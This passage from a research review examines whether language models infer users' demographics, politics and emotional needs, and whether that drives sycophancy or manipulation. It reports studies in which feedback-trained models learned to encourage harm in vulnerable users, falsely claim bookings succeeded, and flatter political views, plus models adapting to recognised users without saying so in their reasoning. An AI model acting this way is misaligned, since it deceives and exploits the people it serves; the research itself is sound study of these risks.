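Subtracting α times the component along v is ablation when α is 1, because it removes exactly that component. The researchers also tried values up to 5. If the component is 2, an α of 5 turns it into −8, which is four times as large and in the opposite direction. The headline results at high α are therefore closer to steering than to removal.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of films tagged for the target attribute in some of the 18 tests. "Best setting" is the value of α that reduced the share most, and the last column shows the effect of telling the model to ignore the attribute.

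| Target (other cue) | Exact removal | Best setting | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, race (age) | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, race (gender) | −1.9 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral, gender (race) | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral, race (gender) | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Llama, race (gender) | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama, gender (race) | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Llama, age (race) | +2.6 | +1.8 | −7.3 |

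At the best setting, the share fell significantly in 7 of the 18 tests, but in only 3 with exact removal (α = 1). The strongest result, for gender in Mistral, nearly disappears there. Even in Qwen, exact removal did about as well as the instruction in one of the two race tests and worse in the other. In Llama, the instruction led to fewer films tagged for gender and age, but ablation did not.

The results for race in Qwen are still good evidence that the model uses the direction. The researchers compared exact removal of the direction with random changes of the same size. In a separate run, removal lowered the share of race-tagged films by 6.0 points in the conversations that also had age cues, while the random change raised it by 0.9 points.

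Removal was selective only in some cases. Pushing against gender in Mistral left race-tagged films almost unchanged. In Qwen, the best setting for race also cut age-tagged films by 10.4 points, and the best setting for gender cut age-tagged films by 12.8 points but gender-tagged films by only 3.0. General ability declined little, by at most 2.8 points on a test of school and college subjects. The recommendations changed a good deal, however. Their overlap with the original lists was 0.76 to 0.89 after exact removal and 0.39 to 0.59 when α was 5.

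The researchers also computed a direction from conversations in which the user stated their group openly. This direction depends less on the topics of the implicit cues, so it is a better test of whether the model responds to an inferred group. It shifted the plot summaries in the expected way for all nine combinations of model and attribute pair they tried, though usually less than the original direction did. These results are suggestive at most, because they come from the best setting for each combination and large random changes can also shift the summaries.

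Yan and colleagues did not check whether a new probe could still recover the user's group after ablation. Their film results also cannot show whether suppressing the cues is good for users. If the user really is a child, a model that ignores signs of the user's age may recommend something unsuitable.

### Two effects that may not join up

Chen and colleagues describe the experiments in their 2025 workshop paper as a causal mediation analysis with two steps. They measured how words in a user's message change a probe's reading, and they measured how steering along the probe's direction changes the answers. If both effects were linear, the effect of a word through the representation would be a product:

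indirect effect = change in reading caused by the word × change in answer per unit of reading

The poster reports that a cue changes the model's representation of the user, and that changing this representation changes the response. It does not combine the two results, so it leaves open how much of a chatbot's response to a cue depends on that representation. Suppose "yacht" raises the reading for wealth by half a unit, and adding 10 units to it raises the average price of the suggested presents by $60. At $6 per unit, the word raises the price by only $3 through the representation. If mentioning a yacht in a real conversation raises the price by $60, the representation explains a twentieth of the effect.

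In *Decodability is Not Causality*, some features changed a probe's reading but had little effect on the model's answer. A word could change the reading through features like these, while steering along the same direction changes the answer through other features.

Two of Chen and colleagues' results make this less likely. Suggested prices rose gradually as the researchers increased the steering, so the effect did not depend on very strong steering. The steered answers also changed in the same way as when the user stated the attribute, although stating an attribute is a much stronger signal than mentioning a yacht.

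In their abstract, Chen and colleagues call the analysis delicate because the cues are subtle and come with confounding variables. A user who owns a yacht may get expensive suggestions because the model assumes the user is wealthy, or because the conversation is already about luxury goods. Resetting the wealth component in that conversation would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Steering political judgements, votes and rewriting

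The evidence for politics comes from steering. Kim and colleagues had used it to change the slant of essays, and Zhang asked in a 2025 paper whether the same kind of direction also affects other political tasks. Like Kim and colleagues, Zhang trained probes on politicians' names and voting scores. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The bias test used 240 statements that GPT-4o mini had written in the role of 40 members of Congress, on six issues including abortion and military aid to Ukraine. The model being tested classified each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Zhang steered it at seven strengths, from −30 (left) to 30 (right), and correlated the strength with the average label. A negative correlation means that steering left made the model label more statements conservative, and a positive one means that it labeled more of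 them liberal.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

The results are clearest for Llama 2, which called most of the statements conservative when 32 of its heads were steered left, and most of the same statements liberal when they were steered right. Zhang compares this to shifting the model's own point of view, so that everything else seems to lean the other way. In Llama 3.1, however, steering left mostly produced more "liberal" labels, and Zhang suggests that this model treats its own leaning and the bias of a text as one dimension.

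That explanation doesn't fit the −0.55 for Llama 3.1 with 32 heads. It is also unclear why Qwen's correlation goes from −0.67 to 0.35 and then to −0.99 as more heads are steered. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, so it must be above about 0.75 or below about −0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation also measures how steadily the labels changed rather than how much, so a tiny but regular shift would score close to 1.

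Steering might also make a word such as "conservative" more likely without changing how the model judges a statement. This could be tested by checking whether liberal and conservative statements still receive different labels during steering. If nearly all get the same label, steering is determining the label regardless of the statement's content.

Votes were harder to change by steering. Each model answered 40 phrasings of a question about whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Zhang kept the steering strength between −20 and 20 because values outside that range often made the text unreadable. In all three models, the liberal persona voted for Biden nearly every time. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, but steering Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden. The paper describes Qwen as largely resistant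 to steering, while Zhang's 2026 thesis reports a modest shift to the right.

The thesis offers several explanations. A vote may depend on what the model associates with the candidates as well as on ideology. Training with human feedback may favour some political answers. Or the prompt may determine the answer by calling the voter a liberal, which leaves steering little to change. A prompt that doesn't mention the voter's ideology would test that last explanation.

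In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language, and GPT-5 classified the results. The rewrites shifted in whichever political direction the model was steered. Steering left added the phrase "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender students, while steering right made the rewrite trail off into incoherence. In the thesis, Zhang also steered Janus-Pro, a model that generates images, along a political direction learned from text. This changed the style of the pictures and the demographics of the people in them.

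Zhang reports no comparison with random directions for the text tasks. The contrast between left and right is some evidence that not just any disturbance would produce the effects, but the changes of sign in the bias test weaken that evidence. None of the tasks involves a user's politics, since the leaning comes from the researcher's intervention or from a persona named in the prompt.

### Sentiment, politics and demographics compared

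| What the model encodes | Steering changes the output | Removal changes the output | A cue works through the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | yes | yes, unlike random directions | yes, for texts |
| A user's emotional needs | yes | no evidence | separate steps only |
| Politics | yes, but unreliably for votes | unevenly | no evidence |
| A user's age, gender, race or class | yes | in a few tests, best for race | partial evidence |

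The evidence that models act on what they encode is most complete for sentiment, because Tigges and colleagues ablated a sentiment direction and also swapped values between texts along such a direction. But their results concern the sentiment of the text, not the user's sentiment.

Research on the user's own emotional state is at an earlier stage. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had language models score what users wanted, such as emotional support or objective information. They then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. Adding a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", or its negation, to a prompt moved the probes' readings in the expected direction for nearly all the assumptions tested. Since the two versions share almost all their words, a probe that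 simply detected words would have failed this test. Steering the models towards the assumption that users want emotional support made their answers more validating.

Those are again two separate steps, and instructing a model to assume something differs from giving it a cue from an upset user. A direction's effect can also differ from what its label suggests. Steering towards "the user is seeking objectivity" made the answers more evasive, when the researchers had predicted the opposite. Researchers could also reset the emotional-support component to its value for a calm message while the model answers distressed users, and check whether the answers become less consoling.

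*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that activations related to a user's emotions and beliefs predict whether a model will refuse a request. This link is a correlation. The interventions reported in the abstract changed the profile that the model inferred for the user, but the abstract does not report that they changed refusals.

Among demographic traits, the strongest evidence that a model acts on what it encodes is for race in Qwen3-8B. Cues about the user's race changed which films the model recommended. Exact removal of the encoded race information reduced that change, while a random edit of the same size did not. It is still unclear whether the model had inferred the user's race or only followed the topic of the cues.

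For politics, researchers have studied the effect of user cues on answers separately from the effect of activations on answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) discusses behavioural studies in which models adapted their answers to a user described as liberal or conservative. Kim and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, Tam and Zhang showed that pushing a model's activations along a particular direction can change its political output. None of them tested whether a user's political cues move the activations far enough along that direction to change the answer.

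## Personalised answers, agreement with the user's views, and manipulation

A chatbot that acts on what it infers about people could help or harm them. It might explain a diagnosis more gently to a frightened patient than to a medical student, or it might use the patient's fear to sell a treatment. Four terms help distinguish such cases.

Personalisation means changing an answer because of something about the user. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or hiding its purpose, rather than by giving reasons the person could assess. Manipulation doesn't require personalisation. For example, a fake countdown timer on a shopping site pressures every visitor.

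Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether to vaccinate her toddler against measles. From her wording, the chatbot infers that she is anxious and conservative, though she has said neither.

| What the chatbot does | What this is |
|---|---|
| Gives the usual facts calmly, starting with common side effects and how to treat them | personalisation |
| Argues that vaccination protects her family and the newborns at her church | persuasion, tailored to her presumed values |
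| Tells her that her doubts are justified, because she seems to have them | sycophancy |
| Describes a dying child in detail, because frightened people give in sooner | manipulation |

The last answer pushes her towards the choice most doctors would recommend, so influence can be manipulative even when it leads to a good outcome. The argument about family and church is harder to judge. It gives her a true reason that she can assess, but the chatbot chose it based on a guess about her politics. One test is whether an argument would still work if the chatbot explained why it chose that argument. She would probably not mind being told, "I mentioned your family because I thought you would care about them," but being told, "I described the dying child because you seemed easy to frighten," would put her off.

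Omissions are even harder to judge. A chatbot that leaves a very rare allergic reaction out of every short answer is only being brief. If it tells calm parents about the reaction but not a worried mother, it is withholding a relevant fact to steer her, which comes close to manipulation even if she feels better.

Deciding where personalisation becomes sycophancy also requires judgement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which flatters the user's self-image, from perspective sycophancy, which presents the world from the user's viewpoint. Both definitions contain the word "excessively", and no experiment can determine how much is excessive. *Poli-Bias* (2026) defines political sycophancy in a way that researchers can measure, as a shift in the model's analysis towards the user's stated political identity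 while the facts and the task stay the same.

### From inference to manipulation

The worry that chatbots will use what they infer to manipulate people depends on four premises:

1. Models infer a user's mood, politics or other relevant attributes.
2. They change their answers because of what they infer.
3. Tailored messages influence people more than untailored ones.
4. Training, or the company that operates the chatbot, turns the tailoring against the user's interests.

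Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, so the question is how much of each the evidence supports.

### How well models infer what matters

Probes can recover several user attributes from a model's activations, and models can guess people's political party from their forum posts. Timoneda ran scripted conversations with six AI systems, and when asked directly, every system ranked the users correctly from conservative to liberal. The task was fairly easy because the users had stated their views on a political topic over several messages.

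Jain and colleagues tested whether models could infer users' politics from ordinary chatbot use. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending 90 queries on average. Two models then described each student's politics from the conversation history. The students rated the descriptions as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models often declined to guess, typically because the conversations revealed nothing about politics.

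Newer models also make many mistakes. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 scored only 40% to 55% on a test of inferring preferences that users had hinted at but not stated. Models did worse when a preference went against the stereotype for that kind of person, so they would tend to misread, for example, a conservative mother who trusts vaccines.

A false inference about a user can still change an answer and lead to unequal treatment, but manipulation depends more on the inference being accurate. A chatbot that mistakes a woman for a man may give her worse career advice, but mistaking a calm person for an anxious one does not make it better at manipulating them. There is also less evidence on mood than on demographics, since researchers have not found a stored record of the user's mood that a model keeps up to date.

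### Adapting without mentioning it

In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models behave differently with people they recognise. Through the programming tool Claude Code, they gave Claude the details of 280 users: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 members of the public. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was.

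With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just chosen in an ethical dilemma, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. The effect was larger for some individuals, including Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. With her, Claude was 5.0 points less confident in the dilemmas and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

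Claude almost never mentioned the user in its reasoning. A second model found explicit references in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. The researchers could see only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left some references out. In their wider comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. Earlier models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, and GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so in less than 2%, although their behaviour still changed with the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

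Most of these shifts are small, the models received the users' names instead of inferring them from conversation, and the study did not test mood or politics. It still shows that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable place to look for special treatment. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) similarly reports that assistants that found a user's beliefs in simulated emails, messages and notes sometimes followed the user's preference without recording it in their reasoning. The paper does not treat this as deliberate concealment.

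Holmov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an inferred attribute can change what a model does. They edited the activations of Llama-3.1-8B so that it represented the user's intentions as harmless instead of hostile. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%, while editing the user's inferred gender had about the same small effect as a random edit. As in most steering experiments, though, the edit may change the model's estimate more than an ordinary message would.

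### Political sycophancy

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

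The smaller change for progressives may be partly a ceiling effect, because the answers already leaned progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest the models may also treat an anonymous questioner as someone on the left. On 30 of the questions, the researchers had the models predict which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models picked the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time when the person stated no identity, compared with 87% for a self-declared progressive. If this explanation is right, tests of a model's "own" politics partly measure its assumptions about the tester.

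Timoneda's design is closer to ordinary use than a survey question that begins with a party label. Scripted users discussed a topic over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Took no position | Average position when it took one |
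|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 for strong conservatives, 8.4 for strong liberals |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | from 0.1 to 8.2, depending on the user |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | from 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | from 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none |

Claude adapted mainly in whether it took a position, which it did in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. For the systems that usually declined, the averages come from a small set of answers that may not be typical. Only GPT's adaptation on abortion remains under the worst-case assumption about what the missing answers would have been.

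All six systems went along with users' views on pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on abortion was not due to an inability to adapt. On climate change and the moral status of Nazism, five of the six kept the same position for every user, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Timoneda did not test vaccination, but the safety of the measles vaccine, like climate change, is supported by strong scientific evidence. Most of these systems would therefore probably give the anxious mother the same recommendation as anyone else and adapt only the wording.

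GPT's answers also help to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that four open models adopted the positions of left-wing users far more often than those of radical-right users, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservatives shifted the answers more. Without information about the user, GPT's average position on abortion was 6.8. Strong liberals raised it by 1.6 points, and strong conservatives lowered it by 2.0. GPT moved slightly further for the conservatives but only reached a compromise with them, while it agreed with the liberals. Studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which side a model favours, depending on whether they measure movement or agreement.

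A model may also respond differently to a user's identity than to the user's opinions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models news items about policy questions. Each prompt included a profile of one of nine American political groups, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, scored each answer from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

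All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the user's profile, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that responded most to profiles tended to respond least to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing profiles, but moved slightly away from the opinions users stated. Llama-3.3-70B's answers differed by 4.6 points between profiles and 10.3 points between stated opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would miss most of Kimi's sycophancy.

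Answers to prompts with a user profile also looked more balanced than answers to prompts with a stated opinion. The panel judged that 30% of the answers to profiles treated one side as the only defensible one, compared with 38% for stated opinions and 18% for prompts with neither. Fu and colleagues conclude that users would find this kind of sycophancy harder to notice. But their prompt asked for an analysis "for a user whose background is provided below" and told the model not to mention the user's persona or social category. The models may have treated this as a request to tailor the answer, and they were following instructions when they didn't mention the user's group. Supplying the profile without these instructions would show how much the models adapt without being asked.

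### Memory and long conversations

Many chatbots now store facts about a user between conversations. Jain and colleagues tested how this affects personal advice. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum, all told by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, rewrote them for students and asked five models for a verdict. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

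Without any history, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised it by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, with no significant change for GPT-5.1. Supplying the full conversations instead of the profile raised the rate by only 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

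The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Even unrelated conversations, which revealed nothing about the student, made some models more agreeable, Llama 4 Scout by 15 points. A rise in agreement after a long conversation therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned what the user wants to hear.

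In the political part of the study, two models explained a policy on each of ten topics, with and without a student's conversation history, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their views. The history alone made no significant difference. But the more accurately a model had described a student's politics, the more its explanations matched them. Each additional point of accuracy on a five-point scale went with a rise of 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini on the four-point similarity rating. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only 38 students and each rated both the description and the explanations.

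*PersistBench* (2026) found much higher rates in a test built around stored memories. When the memories contained a user's beliefs, most models endorsed them nearly every time, with an average failure rate of 93% on ideological questions. Disabling the memories substantially reduced the failures.

Agreement can also build up within one conversation. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, models adopted 48% of left-wing users' positions at the first turn and 82% at the fifth. For radical-right users, the share rose from 9% to 19%. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked 300 conversations over five turns and found that models typically started balanced and drifted towards the user's side. When users who took a side asked directly for the model's opinion, models drifted this way in 51% of conversations.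 When users argued their case instead, the figure was only 36%, because the models had often conceded the user's points at the first turn.

These studies provide strong evidence that models change their answers in response to what users reveal, but weaker evidence that an inferred attribute causes the change, since most of the users stated their identity or opinions. Subtler cues have changed film recommendations and GPT-5's career advice, but such cues might affect the answers without the model inferring anything about the person.

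### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that tailoring arguments to people makes them more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 900 participants to debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some of the opponents demographic information about the participant. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than those who debated a human without it.

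This figure combines the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 has over people in general, because the comparison changed both the debater and the access to personal data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, which would make it the effect of tailoring alone. Without the data, GPT-4's lead over human opponents was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that tailoring may help, but it is not a good measure of how much.

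A cleaner test compares the same model with and without personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran such tests as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. In some conditions, the model received the participant's initial rating and explanation. In others, the researchers trained the model, or a second model that selected its replies, on data that also included age, gender, party and other personal details.

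Across all the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point. Instructing a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a simple instruction to be persuasive. Personalisation therefore accounted for only a small part of the total effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, which was about 9 or 12 points, depending on the version.

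This result may understate the effect of tailoring, because the model without personal data could still adapt to people during the conversation. Over seven turns on average, people explained their views, and the model could respond to their objections. The experiment therefore measured only the added benefit of having personal data in advance. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, although some of that gain surely came from the conversation containing more information.

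An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of participants by 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, almost exactly what the researchers found. Nothing in their results suggests this pattern, but the small average doesn't rule it out. The possibility matters because concerns about manipulation are mainly about susceptible people.

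However, even 0.43 points may be too high an estimate for a chatbot that has to infer what its user is like. Participants in these experiments told the researchers their opinions and the reasons for them. A model working from hints would have poorer information and would sometimes tailor its message to a mistaken idea of the user.

More recent trials also suggest that information matters more than knowledge of the user. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters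 who had trained against it disappeared. In another trial, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

Evidence on emotional tailoring is scarcer. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect how much people gave. The paper also notes that messages matched to someone's personality or values can outperform generic ones, so the findings on tailoring in general are mixed. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly tested personalisation.

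### When training rewards pleasing the user

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers. According to Timoneda, sycophancy arises because the people who rank answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Framing the Narrative* cites evidence from Perez and colleagues (2023) that this kind of training can make sycophancy worse. But a model usually has no information about the paid worker who will judge an answer, so it can learn only what pleases such workers on average. If developers train on ratings from users themselves, the model can learn what pleases each kind of user.

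Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated kinds of answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers then collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

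| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | support for the urge | encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A booking fails without the user seeing the error | not hearing about the failure | claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | a pleasant experience after doing it | leave out the drawbacks |
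| A user asks a political question | agreement | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In these experiments, every user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy chatbot with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded good advice while a small minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and give everyone else appropriate advice.

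An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful advice 0.1 on average, while the vulnerable 2% rate good advice 0.3 and harmful advice 0.9.

good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

harmful advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116

harmful advice for the vulnerable only: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

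The targeted strategy scores highest however small the vulnerable group is, provided that the model can recognise its members. A user model is dangerous here because, without one, the model's best strategy is to give everyone good advice. The behaviour is also hard to detect from averages, since 98% of the conversations in this calculation are as they should be.

The simulated vulnerable users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to distinguish from other users. But the researchers found the same effect when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. Any clue that predicted which users would reward the model was enough.

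The countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some situations, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead started asking users whether they really wanted to go.

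These results show what such training can produce, but they don't establish that it has had the same effect in commercial chatbots. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues reply that the argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward such answers, which seems plausible.

A related failure occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The episode supports the concern about user ratings, but the model flattered users in general rather than targeting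 vulnerable ones.

Sycophantic advice may also do less harm than it appears to. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, and others decided after talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

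The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with deciding alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push those choices further apart. The chatbot apparently supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version lost most of this benefit but did not push people's choices significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

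Users also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that companies have limited commercial reason to make flattery more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy when they compared 54 other models. But their participants made quick decisions just after forming a leaning, and none had spent weeks confiding in the chatbot. Other experiments have found harm in more personal situations. Conlon and Schwardmann discuss one in which a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic left people less willing to repair a conflict than one instructed to be the opposite.

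Tailoring could work against users through instructions as well as training, because the company that operates a chatbot can tell it to promote a product or a candidate. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments show that persuasion doesn't require an advanced model. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. It is unknown whether those systems tailor their messages to people's inferred weaknesses.

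### What users gain from tailoring

Many people want a chatbot to adapt to them. An explanation of a blood test that suits a nurse may be useless to a twelve-year-old. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* treats matching the depth of an answer to the user's expertise as potentially appropriate, although the paper counts it the same way as any other adaptation in its measurements.

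Tone matters for similar reasons. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort before advice about the estate, but the same comforting words could be sycophantic if the user were asking whether a business plan was sound. Calm and complete information about vaccination may help an anxious parent think about it more clearly, so personalisation can strengthen the reasoning that manipulation bypasses.

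A chatbot can also influence people substantially while leaving them better informed. Timoneda cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and made people more confident in their decisions. Those gains came from advice in general, so they do not show that tailoring caused them.

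Removing all adaptation would therefore have a drawback. In the vaccination example, a developer might let the mother's anxiety affect the tone and order of the answer, but not which risks it includes or what it recommends. The chatbot's guess about her politics would be a poor reason to change any of these, and the guess might be wrong.

### The weakest premise

The claim that tailored messages influence people more than untailored ones is currently the weakest of the four. The largest experiment found a real but very small advantage, even though it gave the models better information than they could usually infer. There is no direct evidence from deployed chatbots that training leads models to tailor answers against users' interests, but an operator could deliberately make a model do this with a few lines of instructions.

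Chatbots can do harm even if tailoring has only a weak effect. They can change opinions with untailored arguments, some of them false, and sycophancy can strengthen a mistaken belief the user already holds. The weak effect weakens only the specific claim that a model gains much more power over a person by inferring things about them. The strongest case for that claim concerns small groups of vulnerable people, whom the persuasion experiments did not set out to study.

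Only the premises that models infer users' attributes and act on them depend on probes, and experiments that compare models' answers also support these premises. The persuasion trials measured people's opinions, and Williams and colleagues measured a model's behaviour after training, so more accurate probes would not change either set of results.

A trial could test the premises together by having people discuss a decision with an open model that has to infer their mood or politics from the conversation. The researchers would ablate the direction for that attribute for half of the participants and a random direction for the other half. If the first group changed their minds less, the model's inferences about them would have contributed to its influence.

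## How people could see, correct or restrict what a model infers about them

Someone who suspects a chatbot has misjudged them usually has no way to check. Chen and colleagues used their 2024 probes for age, gender, education and class to build TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows people the model's inferences about them and lets them change those inferences. These inferences can include protected attributes, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites earlier work that describes showing them to users as ethically necessary.

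### A dashboard beside the chat

TalkTuner lists the four attributes in a panel next to an ordinary chat window. Each starts as "unknown". As the conversation continues, the panel shows the most likely category for each attribute and a confidence percentage. Users can click an arrow to "pin" a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. Pinning steers the model's activations in ten of its layers, without adding any text to the conversation.

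To test the steering, Chen and colleagues asked 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They steered the chatbot towards opposite values of the attribute and had GPT-4 match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some of the changes were bad for users. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights.

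Nineteen people, 11 women and 8 men, tried the dashboard. Most were under 35 with a background in science or technology, and nine had doctorates. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, the dashboard without its controls for another, and the dashboard with its controls for the third. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires and gave a short interview.

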